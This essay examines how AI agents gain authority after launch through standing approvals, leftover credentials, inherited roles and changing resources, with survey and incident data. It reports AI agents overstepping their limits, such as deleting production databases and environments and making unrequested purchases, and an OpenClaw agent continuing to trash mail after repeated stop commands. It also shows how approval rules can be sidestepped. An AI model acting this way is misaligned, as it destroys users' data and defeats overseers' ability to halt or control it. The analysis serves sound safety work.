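# Permission Creep and Normalization of Deviance in Long-Running AI Agent Deployments

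## Agents, permissions and the claim that stakes rise after launch

Permission creep is the growth of an AI agent's authority through steps that nobody assesses together against the purpose and evidence behind the original decision to give it access. An organization might start an agent on a narrow task, give it a little more to do after a few weeks without trouble, and repeat this until the agent can do things that nobody had in mind on the first day. A related idea from the study of accidents is normalization of deviance, the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for the process by which an organization comes to accept departures from its own safety standard because they have repeatedly done no harm. Together, the two ideas suggest that a clean record could itself lead people to take larger risks with an agent.

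### How an agent acts

An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as sending messages, running code or changing records. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), cyber security agencies from five countries describe a typical agent as a large language model with external tools, data sources, a memory and a planning workflow. The model itself only produces text, so to act, it writes a request in a fixed format that names a tool and its inputs, such as the recipient and body of a message. Ordinary software around the model reads the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model works from next. This repeats until the task is over, often with no person watching.

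The tool also has to prove to the mail server or database that it is authorized, using a credential such as a secret key or token. The service checks the credential but not the reason for the request, so the agent can do anything the credential allows, whether or not anyone intended it. The agencies give the example of an agent that installs security patches and has write access to the whole file system. An insider who is not in the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its access covers them too.

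A permission is a technical right to perform one type of action on a given resource. A grant is a person's or organization's decision to give an agent permissions, with whatever conditions they attach. The distinction matters because those conditions may exist only in somebody's head or in the agent's written instructions. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, explains in its documentation that instructions shape what the model tries to do, while separate software enforces the permission rules. If a manager tells an agent to answer only billing questions but gives it a credential for the whole mailbox, the permission covers the whole mailbox.

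### Approval prompts and standing approvals

Designers can add an approval prompt, a request that a person allow or refuse one of the model's proposed actions before a tool carries it out. In Claude Code, the prompt for a typed command shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command, and a question about whether to proceed. The user can answer yes or no. The prompt may also offer two answers that affect later actions. One switches the session to a mode in which a classifier, a separate AI model, reviews actions in the user's place. The other is "Yes, and don't ask again", followed by the pattern of commands it will cover.

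Choosing "don't ask again" creates a standing approval, which allows a whole class of actions without asking again. For a typed command, Claude Code normally saves the rule in a settings file and applies it to future sessions anywhere in the same code repository. An approval to modify files lapses when the session ends. The rule's pattern determines how many commands it covers. A rule for `git log *` covers only the command that shows a project's history, while a rule for `git *` covers every command of the version-control program git, including those that delete work. Users can also write rules that forbid an action or always require a prompt for it. Claude Code checks those rules first, so a standing approval cannot override them.

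It is easy to see why standing approvals appeal to users. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a post on Anthropic's engineering blog, reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. Many also set up blanket rules for convenience, according to the post, and some of these rules are broad enough to let the agent run any code.

### Why a list of permissions is not enough

An agent's authority is everything it can bring about without a further human decision. This is roughly what its permissions allow, minus anything that still needs human approval. Authority therefore grows when someone adds a permission or removes an approval step.

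The settings of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, show the difference. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* separates the sandbox mode, which determines what the agent can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when it must stop and ask. Suppose the sandbox lets Codex write only inside the current project folder and keeps the network off. Under the "untrusted" policy, Codex can edit files there freely but needs approval to run any command outside a known-safe set. Under "on-request", it can run commands in that folder without approval, and must ask only to go beyond the folder or reach the network. An auditor who listed what the agent can touch would find no change after a switch from "untrusted" to "on-request", because the sandbox is the same, even though Codex could now run commands outside the known-safe set without approval if they stayed within the sandbox.

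OpenAI also lets users send eligible approval requests to a reviewing agent instead of a person. The reviewing agent may be a good check, but no human makes the decision, so the requesting agent's authority has grown here too under the definition above.

The first approximation can also be wrong because some permissions let their holder gain others. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a tutorial paper on computer security, Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether a user called O'Hara has any way to get at a certain file. To answer, one must check whether O'Hara has access, whether O'Hara can change the record of who has access, whether O'Hara can change who may change that record, and so on. The same problem arises with an agent that can edit its own settings file or pass a request to another agent with wider access. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners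 therefore advise organizations to prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges.

### An example: the support-mailbox agent

Suppose a firm puts an agent on its customer-support mailbox and expands the agent's work four times in eight months. No incident occurs before any of these expansions.

| Month | What the agent does | What the firm changes | What it takes to undo a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
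| 0 (launch) | Reads incoming mail and lists what is urgent | Gives permission to read the mailbox | Staff correct the list |
| 1 | Drafts replies, which staff check and send | Gives permission to manage drafts | Staff delete the draft |
| 3 | Sends replies unreviewed | Removes the staff check | Nobody can recall the message; the firm can only write again |
| 5 | Edits customer records | Gives permission to write to the customer database | Staff restore the old entry, if the firm kept it |
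| 8 | Merges and deletes records in bulk | Gives permission to merge and delete many records at once | Staff rebuild from a backup, if there is a recent one |

Unlike in the other months, the firm gives the agent no new permission in month 3, which is realistic. If the firm's mail runs on Gmail, Google's list of permissions has one entry for viewing messages and another for managing drafts, which also covers sending. No entry covers drafting alone, so the firm gave the agent the technical ability to send in month 1. For the next two months, only the firm's practice of having someone read each draft first kept a bad one from reaching a customer. Google does reserve immediate permanent deletion of mail, bypassing the trash, for its broadest permission, but it doesn't separate sending from drafting, which is the distinction that matters in month 3.

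The stakes rise over the eight months. Stakes here means how much harm a wrong action could do, counting its size, its reach and whether anyone can undo it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists eleven task characteristics that bear on how to delegate, and two of them are close to this meaning of stakes. Criticality is the task's importance and the severity of the consequences if it goes wrong, and reversibility is the degree to which someone can undo its effects. The paper's examples happen to follow the mailbox agent's path quite closely. Drafting an email and flagging a database entry count as reversible, while sending an external email and deleting a database count as irreversible.

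The three components can vary independently. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that was booking gym classes for its user. The assistant made unapproved changes in the booking system, including removing another customer from a waiting list. The harm was very small, but it affected someone who had nothing to do with the assistant, and the assistant could not reverse it.

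The definition of stakes leaves out how likely a wrong action is. The mailbox agent might well make fewer mistakes in month 8 than in month 1, but the stakes would still be higher. If it mistakes two customers for the same person while drafting a reply, staff may catch the error before the reply confuses a customer. If it applies the same faulty rule during a bulk merge, it could damage thousands of records before anyone looks.

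### Least privilege, and people who change jobs

The standard security rule for how much access to give is the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder write that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", and they compare this to the military rule of need-to-know. Their main reason is that it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the number of ways privileged programs can interact, which means fewer unintended uses, and it leaves fewer programs to audit if misuse is suspected. These reasons hold even when neither the program nor its user is malicious, so the principle suits agents that try to be helpful but sometimes make mistakes.

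The least set of privileges depends on the job. Saltzer and Schroeder describe an airline where reservation clerks can make and cancel bookings, and boarding clerks can also print the passenger lists for their own flights. The airline might want to keep those lists from reservation clerks so that a police request for one goes to the right level of management. Suppose, going beyond their example, that a boarding clerk moves to the reservations desk and keeps the old login. The clerk does the new work well, so nobody has reason to notice the leftover privilege until the police call for a list and the clerk, wanting to help, prints it.

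This is why organizations review the access of employees who change jobs. The new job requires a different minimum set of permissions, the old permissions remain until someone removes them, and surplus access goes unnoticed because it doesn't disrupt daily work. Saltzer and Schroeder similarly observe that design errors that create unwanted access paths go unnoticed in normal use, because normal use doesn't include trying those paths.

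For an employee, an event such as a transfer or a new manager can at least prompt the review. The mailbox agent's job changes four times without any such event. By month 8 it is doing the work of a database administrator, but the firm's inventory may still list it as a tool for reading support mail.

Least privilege allows all four steps, since an agent that is meant to merge records needs the right to merge them. But it requires someone to work out the least set of permissions afresh when the job changes, and to remove whatever the new job doesn't need. Saltzer and Schroeder thought that provisions for changing access were at least as important as those for setting it initially. They also urged designers to be sceptical of proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier authority check, since the authority might have changed. They had in mind checks that a computer performs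 on every access, but a firm that relies in month 8 on its launch review is doing much the same thing.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a scenario in which an organization gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates the permissions only at initial deployment. Other agents gradually come to rely on its outputs. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's access, and uses it to modify contracts and approve payments under an identity that looks legitimate in the logs. The access was too broad from the first day and what grew afterwards was other agents' reliance on the agent, so this is not quite permission creep. The agencies' examples of "scope creep" also involve access that was too wide by design, such as a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings. They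 recommend phased deployment, in which operators increase an agent's access and autonomy step by step while evaluating it continuously. Growth in authority is therefore not a fault in itself, but it becomes permission creep when nobody assesses the steps together.

### The claim

The claim is that the stakes of using agents rise mainly within deployments, after the launch checks, because people extend the authority of an agent that has run for a while without trouble. (A deployment is one agent at work for one user or organization, from launch until retirement.) Whoever checks the mailbox agent at launch assesses an agent that reads mail, and may correctly conclude that not much can go wrong. The agent that later deletes customer records in bulk belongs to the same deployment and may run on the same model, but they did not assess it with that authority. If the claim is right, the serious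 risks from agents arrive months after launch, at different times in different organizations, and follow from decisions that may have seemed too minor to write down. Even good testing before launch would then miss much of what matters. If instead most agents receive broad access on their first day, or if organizations reassess them properly each time they extend that access, then launch checks and those later reviews already happen when the risk arises.

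## How an agent's authority grows after launch

An agent's authority can grow after launch in at least six ways, and in several of them nobody decides to give the agent anything. Such growth counts as permission creep when three conditions hold. First, the agent can now bring about more without a human decision than it could at its baseline, which is the authority it had when someone last assessed that authority as a whole (usually at launch). Second, the growth came in steps after that point. Third, nobody has since assessed the agent's total authority against the purpose and evidence of the original grant.

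The third condition is the hardest to meet because permissions combine. Five people could each competently approve one step and still produce permission creep. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, give the example of a tool that reads files and a tool that sends data over the network. Each may look low-risk, but an agent with both can leak the files. One team could approve the first tool in March and another the second in June without either team approving the ability to leak files. Zhang and Zhang also point out that nobody can compute, in general, everything an agent could achieve by chaining its permitted actions. Those actions may include running arbitrary programs, and no algorithm can predict what every program will do. Anyone assessing an agent's combined permissions therefore has to err toward overestimating what it can do.

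### Permissions that outlast their task

The most familiar way an agent gains authority is through a fix for an access error. An agent tries to read a storage folder, the cloud service refuses, and the job stalls. An engineer adds the missing permission and the job finishes, but nothing reminds anyone to remove the permission afterwards. According to Amazon Web Services' guidance for people who build agents, *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, a common mistake is to widen permissions in response to access errors without asking whether the agent should have attempted the access, and then never revoke them.

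*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 documented incidents, describes how a coding agent used a leftover credential to delete the production database of a company called PocketOS. The agent, running in the editor Cursor, was working on a routine task in a test environment. It used an access token that had been issued for managing the company's internet domains at the hosting provider Railway, and deleted the database and every volume-level backup in roughly nine seconds. The token had carried destructive rights since it was issued, so this is not purely a case of authority growing after launch, but it shows that a credential made for one job can remain usable in another.

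### Standing approvals that replace prompts

A standing approval raises an agent's authority without adding any permission, as the coding-agent settings described earlier show. What the approved actions do can also change later. Suppose a developer lets an agent run the project's test script without asking. The rule names the script but doesn't fix its contents, so if the agent can also edit project files freely, it can change what the script does and then run it without triggering a prompt at either step.

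Android phones had a milder version of the same problem. Android sorted permissions into groups, and once a user had accepted one permission from a group, the system automatically granted any others from that group that an update requested. An app allowed to read the calendar could therefore gain permission to change it. Taylor and Martinovic (2016), in *Quantifying Permission-Creep in the Google Play Store*, found that app updates added permission to change the calendar more often than any other. Updates also removed it most often, which may mean that developers were unsure whether they needed it.

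### Credentials inherited from a person or another agent

An agent that works inside an employee's account usually acts with the employee's credentials, which were scoped for a person. In December 2025 an AWS engineer assigned Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to fix a bug. According to Wang and colleagues, Kiro inherited the engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass a rule requiring two people to approve production changes. It decided to delete and recreate the environment, and an AWS service in mainland China went offline for roughly 13 hours.

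Amazon disputes the press coverage. In a public reply to the Financial Times, it attributes the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Amazon says the interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a service for tracking spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer inquired about it. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack, a technology news site, that Kiro requests authorization before every action by default, and that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected". Accounts of the sign-off also differ. Wang and colleagues describe an existing two-person rule, while The Decoder, another news site, reports that the AI tools had operator-level permissions and no peer review. Amazon lists mandatory peer review for production access among the safeguards it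 added afterwards.

The dispute has limited bearing on how authority grows. An agent can inherit a role with broader permissions than expected by this route, and nobody had to decide that Kiro in particular should be able to delete a production environment. The case is permission creep in the strict sense if the role had widened step by step, or if Kiro had moved into it from a narrower one without a fresh assessment. If someone misconfigured the role at the start, the original grant was a mistake and the case isn't permission creep.

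Agents can also inherit permissions from each other. A coding agent may start a second agent to release a new version. Unless the surrounding software restricts it, the second agent gets all of the first one's permissions, even though the user assessed only the first. Zhang and Zhang argue that permission to create a helper does not justify giving the helper all of its parent's permissions.

### A task that moves into a more consequential phase

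A coding agent spends the morning editing and testing on a developer's machine. In the afternoon, the tests pass and it pushes the work to a shared repository, where other people and systems will pick it up. Its model, tools and permissions have not changed, but a mistake now reaches further and may be harder to undo. Zhang and Zhang list going from drafting to sending, and from browsing to buying, as the same kind of move. Similarly, Soto (2026) argues in *When One Task Becomes Another* that an agent working around obstacles can keep a legitimate goal but exceed the authority people gave it for the original task. Soto would have the system around the agent decide again at each such transition whether the new action is permitted.

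Whether the agent's authority grew in the afternoon depends on whether it could already push in the morning. If it could always push without an approval prompt, only its use of that authority has changed. The fault is then in the original grant, which was too broad but did no harm until the task reached the dangerous part. If the developer used to do the pushing and now tells the agent to finish the job by itself, that is permission creep. The agent's authority has grown although nobody changed a setting, as it did when the support-mailbox firm stopped checking replies.

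### An old permission that comes to reach more

An agent's authority can grow even when its permissions stay the same, because the resources they cover change. For example, an agent with read access to a shared folder can read the payroll file that a colleague saves there a year later.

A much larger example involves Google's API keys, the strings that programs present to use its services. Google spent over a decade telling developers that these keys were not secrets, according to Leon's *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, an article from the company Truffle Security. Developers therefore put keys for Google Maps in the public code of their web pages. But Gemini, Google's family of AI models, accepts the same keys. Leon's team scanned millions of websites and found nearly 3,000 public keys that now also worked for Gemini. A stranger could use them to reach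 uploaded files and cached data or to run up charges. The developer Willison (2026) stresses that a key was harmless when its owner published it and became dangerous later, when someone enabled Gemini on the same project. ThaiCERT's *Thousands of Publicly Exposed Google Cloud API Keys Risk Unauthorized Access* (2026) adds that the keys gained this access without any explicit warning to users. These were keys on websites rather than permissions of agents, but an agent holding one would have gained the same access in the same way.

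Wang and colleagues include a related case in which Microsoft Copilot could return material from GitHub repositories that the owners had since made private or deleted, because Microsoft's search engine Bing had kept copies. The security company Lasso found the problem when one of its own private repositories turned up in Copilot. TechCrunch's *Thousands of exposed GitHub repositories, now private, can still be accessed* (2025) puts the total at more than 20,000 repositories from more than 16,000 organizations. Microsoft classified the issue as "low severity" and stopped linking to Bing's copies in December 2024, though Lasso maintains that Copilot could still reach the data. The owners narrowed what was public while Copilot's access stayed the same, which left the same kind of gap that growing access creates between what a system can reach and what anyone still intends it to reach.

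### An agent that changes while the grant persists

Many agents keep notes between tasks, save procedures that worked as reusable "skills", and run on models that the vendor replaces from time to time. Zhang and Zhang describe a coding agent that a user has authorized to diagnose a failing test. The agent later stores untrusted tool output as a general rule, or swaps its local test routine for one that calls a network service. If the permissions stay in force, the altered agent holds rights that the user gave to the earlier version.

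An agent's behavior can change a lot without any growth in its authority. Among the incidents that Wang and colleagues collected is a Claude agent that ran an office vending business for three weeks. Customers kept talking it into lower prices, until it set them to zero, gave away stock, bought a live fish and went broke. It had been able to set prices from the beginning, but someone who watched it in the first week would have learned little about how it would behave in the third. A new skill or a stronger model can also widen authority itself. An agent that has write access to a database but can't compose a working bulk-delete command gains the ability to delete records in bulk when its next model can write one.

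### Authorization drift

In a July 2026 paper, Zhang and Zhang fit most of these routes into one model. They first distinguish three properties that people often confuse. Competence is what the agent can infer or plan. Affordance is which actions the surrounding software lets it attempt, such as deleting records through a tool. Authority is which effects the surrounding system will permit on the user's behalf. Giving the support-mailbox agent a better model increases its competence, and connecting a deletion tool increases its affordance. The customer records are at risk only if the agent also has the authority to delete them, meaning that the database will accept the deletion.

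Authorization can then drift in two ways. Its reach can grow, with an unchanged grant allowing more effects than before, as happened with the Google keys. The need, or the authority that the current task requires, can also change. Zhang and Zhang define need as the collection of all sets of effects that would be sufficient for at least one plan that completes the task. They use a collection because there may be no single smallest set. For example, one plan might require reading a local password and another calling a remote service, and neither requirement contains the other.

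They then prove by construction that the minimum authority an agent needs can rise, fall, or change without doing either. For example, an agent might be able to test its code only by running the tests locally. If a new test program also reports results to a remote server, every workable plan requires network access, so the minimum rises. Replacing a check that uses the network with a local one lowers the minimum. Replacing a plan that reads the password with one that calls the remote service changes the minimum without making it larger or smaller. The minimum also changes when the task moves from testing to pushing, even if everything else stays fixed.

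This suggests why authority tends to grow rather than fluctuate. When need rises above the grant, the work stops and somebody has a reason to extend it. When need falls, the work carries on and nobody has a reason to do anything. Zhang and Zhang find the same ratchet even in a system that adjusts authority automatically on evidence of good performance. The evidence accumulates and never lapses, so the software keeps proposing whatever level it last justified, and authority climbs to its limit and stays there unless a rule makes unused rights expire. (Their own proposal includes a fixed limit that no performance can raise.)

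They sort the changes that can make an old grant stale into six classes:

| Class of change | Examples | Why the old grant may no longer fit |
|---|---|---|
| Control state | New model, instructions, skill or stored memory | The agent now chooses its actions differently |
| Capability | New tool, credential or service; a tool that works differently | The same task may have different effects |
| Delegation | New helper agent; a helper with a changed model | An agent that the user never assessed may use the user's rights |
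| Task or phase | Testing to publishing; drafting to sending | The next action has graver or less reversible consequences |
| Trust context | A web page, email or tool output becomes lasting input | Outside text may redirect the agent with no visible change in its tools |
| Enforcement | New approval policy, sandbox, logging or rollback | The safeguard that made the grant acceptable may be weaker |

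The classes overlap. A stored memory that becomes a general instruction belongs to both control state and trust context. Standing approvals fall under enforcement, where a change in the safeguards can matter as much as a change in the agent. Zhang and Zhang argue only that someone should be able to tell which of these changes call for a new authorization, not that all of them do. Their paper is a formalization, and they have not measured how often any of the six classes occurs in practice.

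### What permission creep is not

In computer security, privilege escalation usually means that an attacker exploits a flaw to gain rights nobody granted. Permission creep can happen without an attacker or a flaw, but it makes an attacker's work easier because an agent with wide access is worth deceiving. Wang and colleagues describe an agent at a financial services firm that exported 45,000 customer records after someone phrased the request as routine administration. The agent could already make the export without approval, so the attacker did not have to escalate privileges.

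Creep also differs from an agent overstepping its instructions. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on the journalist's card. Operator already had the means to buy, but it went beyond the request. Wang and colleagues code such cases separately as "boundary violation", which they found in 261 incidents. Creep is a change in the agent's authority, and it can badly affect even an agent that has never exceeded its instructions. The two compound each other, because the harm from overstepping depends on how much authority has built up by then.

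Growth in capability is easy to confuse with growth in authority because both make an agent more powerful. A new model gains authority if it can use an old permission for something its predecessor could not do, and this contributes to creep if nobody reconsiders the permission. A model that only writes better replies to customers has become more capable without gaining authority.

A planned staged rollout is the hardest to distinguish from permission creep from the outside, because an agent's authority may grow by the same steps in both. The firm with the mailbox agent would have run a staged rollout if it had written down every stage before launch and, at each one, assessed everything the agent could do by then. If it had still followed that schedule but asked at month 8 only whether month 5 had gone well, the rollout would have turned into permission creep.

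If a user gives an agent full access on its first day and switches off every permission prompt, there is no permission creep, because the access was not expanded in later steps. The agent may still be more dangerous than any that gained its authority gradually. The definition is right to exclude this case because the remedy is a better decision at launch, and later review could not have prevented the first day's exposure. Even this agent's authority can grow, though, if the systems it connects to expand or its model improves.

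In the other case, an organization extends an agent's access considerably but properly reviews all of it each time. This isn't permission creep either, because each review sets a new baseline from which later growth is measured. Such a deployment can still be evidence that stakes rise after launch, but not that they rise unexamined. A review resets the baseline only if it covers all of the agent's access, so signing a form that lists only the new permission doesn't count. A full assessment that reaches the wrong conclusion does reset the baseline, and the resulting failure is one of judgment.

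### A measured parallel from Android apps

Every version of an Android app lists its permissions, so anyone can see how they change without access to company records. In *Permission Evolution in the Android Ecosystem* (2012), Wei, Gomez and colleagues compared 1,703 versions of 237 popular apps, each with a history of at least three years. They counted 857 additions of a permission and 183 deletions. Changes in Android itself explained fewer than 2% of these, so the growth came almost entirely from the apps' developers. About 66% of the increases included at least one permission that Android labels "dangerous", a class that covers personal data and sensitive device functions.

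Much of the added access may have served new features. To find unneeded access, Wei and colleagues ran a tool that compares the permissions an app requests with those its code can use. About 20% of the apps acquired surplus permissions as they added new ones. Another 25% had a surplus in their first version and kept it, and roughly 12% started with a surplus and later dropped it. Excess access at launch was nearly twice as common as excess that developed later, which is evidence against creep being the main source of the problem.

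The sample consisted of successful apps that had survived for years. Taylor and Martinovic later covered nearly the whole Google Play Store, about 1.6 million apps, in seven snapshots between October 2014 and June 2016. They looked only at dangerous permissions and used "permission-creep" for how these change across versions, whether or not anyone reviewed the changes. Most apps (86%) received no update between one snapshot and the next. Among updated apps, 13.2% added at least one dangerous permission in an average quarter and 7.9% removed at least one. Over the 20 months, the average number of dangerous permissions rose from 5.1 to 5.5 for the most downloaded apps and from 3.47 to 3.50 for the least downloaded.

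Android permissions did tend to accumulate, but fairly slowly, and removals were far from rare. The comparison with agents is loose because an app's developer decides which permissions to request and requests the same ones from every user, whereas an agent's permissions depend on the person or firm that runs it. The Android figures also don't cover approval steps, so they include no equivalent to removing an agent's approval prompt.

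### What the incident record can show

The closest thing to a count for agents themselves comes from Wang and colleagues (November 2026). They started with 3,754 records from two public collections of AI incidents, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database. They searched for the names of 98 agent products, for an "agentic" tag, and for the words "agent" and "bot" in titles, which left 950 candidates after they removed duplicates. They excluded 255 because the system was not an agent, no actual failure or harm had occurred, or the failure did not arise between an agent and the people around it, leaving 695 incidents.

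Two of the researchers wrote short descriptions of what failed in 200 randomly chosen incidents and grouped the descriptions into types. After more than sixteen rounds of revision, they had 12 types of failure, and one incident could belong to several. They coded autonomy as low if a person took part in each of the agent's contributions, and as high if the agent made and acted on decisions itself between points of human involvement. To test the scheme, both researchers independently coded the same 139 incidents.

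The type closest to permission creep is "overextension of delegated authority", in which permissions or decisions that users delegated for one purpose gradually extend into broader activities. Wang and colleagues assigned 44 incidents to it, 16 at low autonomy and 28 at high. The two coders agreed well on this type, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 (1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). But the type is broader than permission creep, since it includes the Copilot case, where access continued after the basis for it had ended, and the Kiro case, where an agent may have received all its access at once.

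Of the 695 incidents, 44 (about 6%) involve overextended authority; the share is 12% among high-autonomy incidents and 4% among the others. Wang and colleagues rightly don't treat these shares as rates for agent failures in general. The two collections contain only publicized failures, and probably favor severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language news. The high-autonomy incidents come mostly from the later years of a decade in which the systems changed a great deal. The search also missed some cases. Of 280 randomly sampled records that it had passed over, 23 qualified, which suggests that it missed roughly 230 incidents, or about a quarter of the true total in these collections.

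Even a better search could not produce a rate, because nobody knows how many agents were running, for how long, or with what authority. The two collections also don't record whether an approval step existed before the harm. And because they cover only incidents, they omit permission creep where nothing has yet gone wrong, such as a firm whose agent has gained the right to delete customer records over eight months without incident.

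## Whether stakes rise mainly after launch

The claim that the stakes of using agents rise mainly after launch rests on five premises:

1. Agents start with narrow authority.
2. Their authority grows while they are in use.
3. People extend it because nothing has gone wrong, without fresh evidence that the agent is fit for the larger job.
4. The added authority carries higher stakes.
5. Checks at launch do not cover it.

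The argument depends on all of its premises, but nobody seems to have published a study that follows many deployments from launch to retirement and records what each agent could do throughout. The evidence is therefore indirect, and much stronger for some premises than for others.

### How much authority agents start with

Deployers commonly take some precautions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls (single requests by a model to use a tool). About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement, and 73% appeared to involve a human in some way. Anthropic's own model, Claude, made these judgments and sometimes saw a person where there was none, so the company treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) cites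 a survey in which 68% of those who deploy agents restrict them, typically to ten steps or fewer before a human intervenes. But a step limit doesn't narrow an agent's authority, since an agent with the right credential can delete a database in one step.

Security staff report looser practice. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), a survey of 228 IT and security professionals, 74% said that agents often receive more access than they need, and 52% said that agents at least sometimes inherit access meant for humans or other systems. The survey also found that 31% of organizations let agents operate under human user identities. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, so it had an interest in the answers. The figures don't separate access that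 was excessive at launch from access that became excessive later. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) describes a larger survey that bears more directly on launch. Of the 1,100 IT and security decision-makers surveyed, 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards.

Some agents start out in work where mistakes can do serious harm. Landymore's *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake* mentions an OpenAI researcher who claims to have lost $450,000 through OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on its user's own computer. The researcher had given the agent a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, and it sent all its tokens to a stranger who begged for money. Wang and colleagues recount that in July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a founder's production database despite an explicit freeze on changes.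 Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* places the Replit deletion within a 12-day experiment, which leaves little time for authority to build up gradually.

A deployment can have high stakes from the first day and still be run carefully. In *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, Avinash Vootkuri, a data scientist at a large retailer, tells Goldman (2026) about a security system whose agents investigate alerts and decide which ones to escalate. A wrong decision could block legitimate customers or let an attacker in, so Vootkuri's team keeps the agents within tight bounds.

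So stakes rise mainly after launch in some deployments, but not in many others. Android apps showed a similar mix, with more surplus permissions dating from the first version than from later ones. A launch check could in principle catch excess access that an agent has from the start.

### How authority changes with use

The best evidence of growth comes from Claude Code. Among people who signed up after September 19, 2025, Anthropic measured how often interactive sessions used full auto-approval, which lets the agent run without any manual approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used it roughly 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Anthropic interprets the gradual rise as a sign that trust builds over time.

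Part of the rise may instead reflect which users reach 750 sessions. Anthropic published the study on February 18, 2026, so anyone who had reached that number by then had averaged about five sessions a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have preferred auto-approval from their first week. The curve compares users at different levels of experience, so it could slope upward even if no individual changed a setting. Anthropic also points out that Claude Code asked for approval by default, so some users may have been adjusting it to their preferences as they learned to use it. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often than new ones, which suggests that many are still watching.

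Even at face value, these figures only partly support the claim. The rate among new users is already about half that of the most experienced users, so on this measure agents have roughly half of their eventual authority near the start.

Users' settings files are a second source. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule, which is a standing approval, for Bash, the shell in which Claude Code runs commands. The share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every 5 weeks. Some of these rules are narrow, but 5% of users had one that allows any shell command, and another 43% had one that covers an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can do almost anything the user's account can. The post doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all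 active users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. If they are shares of those with a rule, about a quarter of active users did. The post also reports that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed.

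These figures don't show what happened in any single deployment. They are totals over a changing population, and Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026 alone. The share of users with an allow-rule can rise because long-standing users write rules or because new users write one in their first hour, and only the former is growth after launch. Similarly, a session that starts without prompts may belong to an agent that had full authority from its first day. The totals also don't show what the agents could reach. Bypassing every prompt is much riskier on a laptop with production credentials than inside a disposable virtual machine.

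Organizations report a similar shift. In the survey Zorz describes, 70% said AI now acts on its own in cases where a person would have had to sign off a year earlier. An organization could truthfully say this whether it had given an existing agent more freedom or launched a new one that had more from the start.

Organizations also sometimes reduce an agent's authority. Executives at Meta and other companies banned OpenClaw from work machines, according to Landymore. Amazon added mandatory peer review after the Kiro interruption. The design company Figma disabled a tool that kept reproducing Apple's Weather app, and Wang and colleagues note that no narrower restriction was available. When organizations in the Cloud Security Alliance survey need to contain an agent, 49% disable its identity or revoke its tokens, and 33% remove or change its access policies in real time. The survey does not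 count how often they take these steps or later restore the access. Organizations make such cuts in response to a visible incident or a known danger, so they are unlikely to restrict an agent whose authority has grown without trouble.

### Summer Yue's inbox

Totals also show little about why people extend an agent's authority, but one user explained her reasons publicly. Summer Yue is director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, where her job is to keep AI systems doing what people intend. In early 2026 she was running OpenClaw on a Mac mini. For weeks she had it suggest what to archive or delete in what she called a toy inbox of unimportant mail, and it worked well.

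In February Yue pointed the agent at her real inbox. Her message, which Willison (2026) reproduces, asked it to "check this inbox too and suggest what you would archive or delete", and to take no action until she told it to. A model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session fills that space, the software compresses the earlier text, a step called compaction. Yue's inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and by her account the agent lost her instruction in the process.

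The agent then started to clear the inbox. One of its commands included the note "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for messages on a keep list. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked from her phone what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, told it to stop, and then wrote "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent carried on. By the time she ran to the Mac mini and killed all the processes on it, the agent had trashed or archived hundreds of emails. Mail in the trash or archive is usually recoverable, so the lasting harm may have been small.

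Another user asked Yue whether she had been testing the agent's guardrails on purpose. She called it a "rookie mistake" and said she had become overconfident because the workflow had worked on the toy inbox for weeks. She wrote in another post that the agent had gained her trust.

Her trust explains why the agent had access to the real inbox, but not why it deleted the mail. As far as she could tell, the immediate cause was the lost instruction, and the same thing could have happened on the first day if she had started with the real inbox. Even that cause is uncertain. Windows Central quotes her as saying that she had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, and that she might have missed something. The agent told her afterwards that it remembered her instruction and had violated it. But she had just asked about the instruction, so the reply is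 weak evidence that it was still in the model's context during the deletion.

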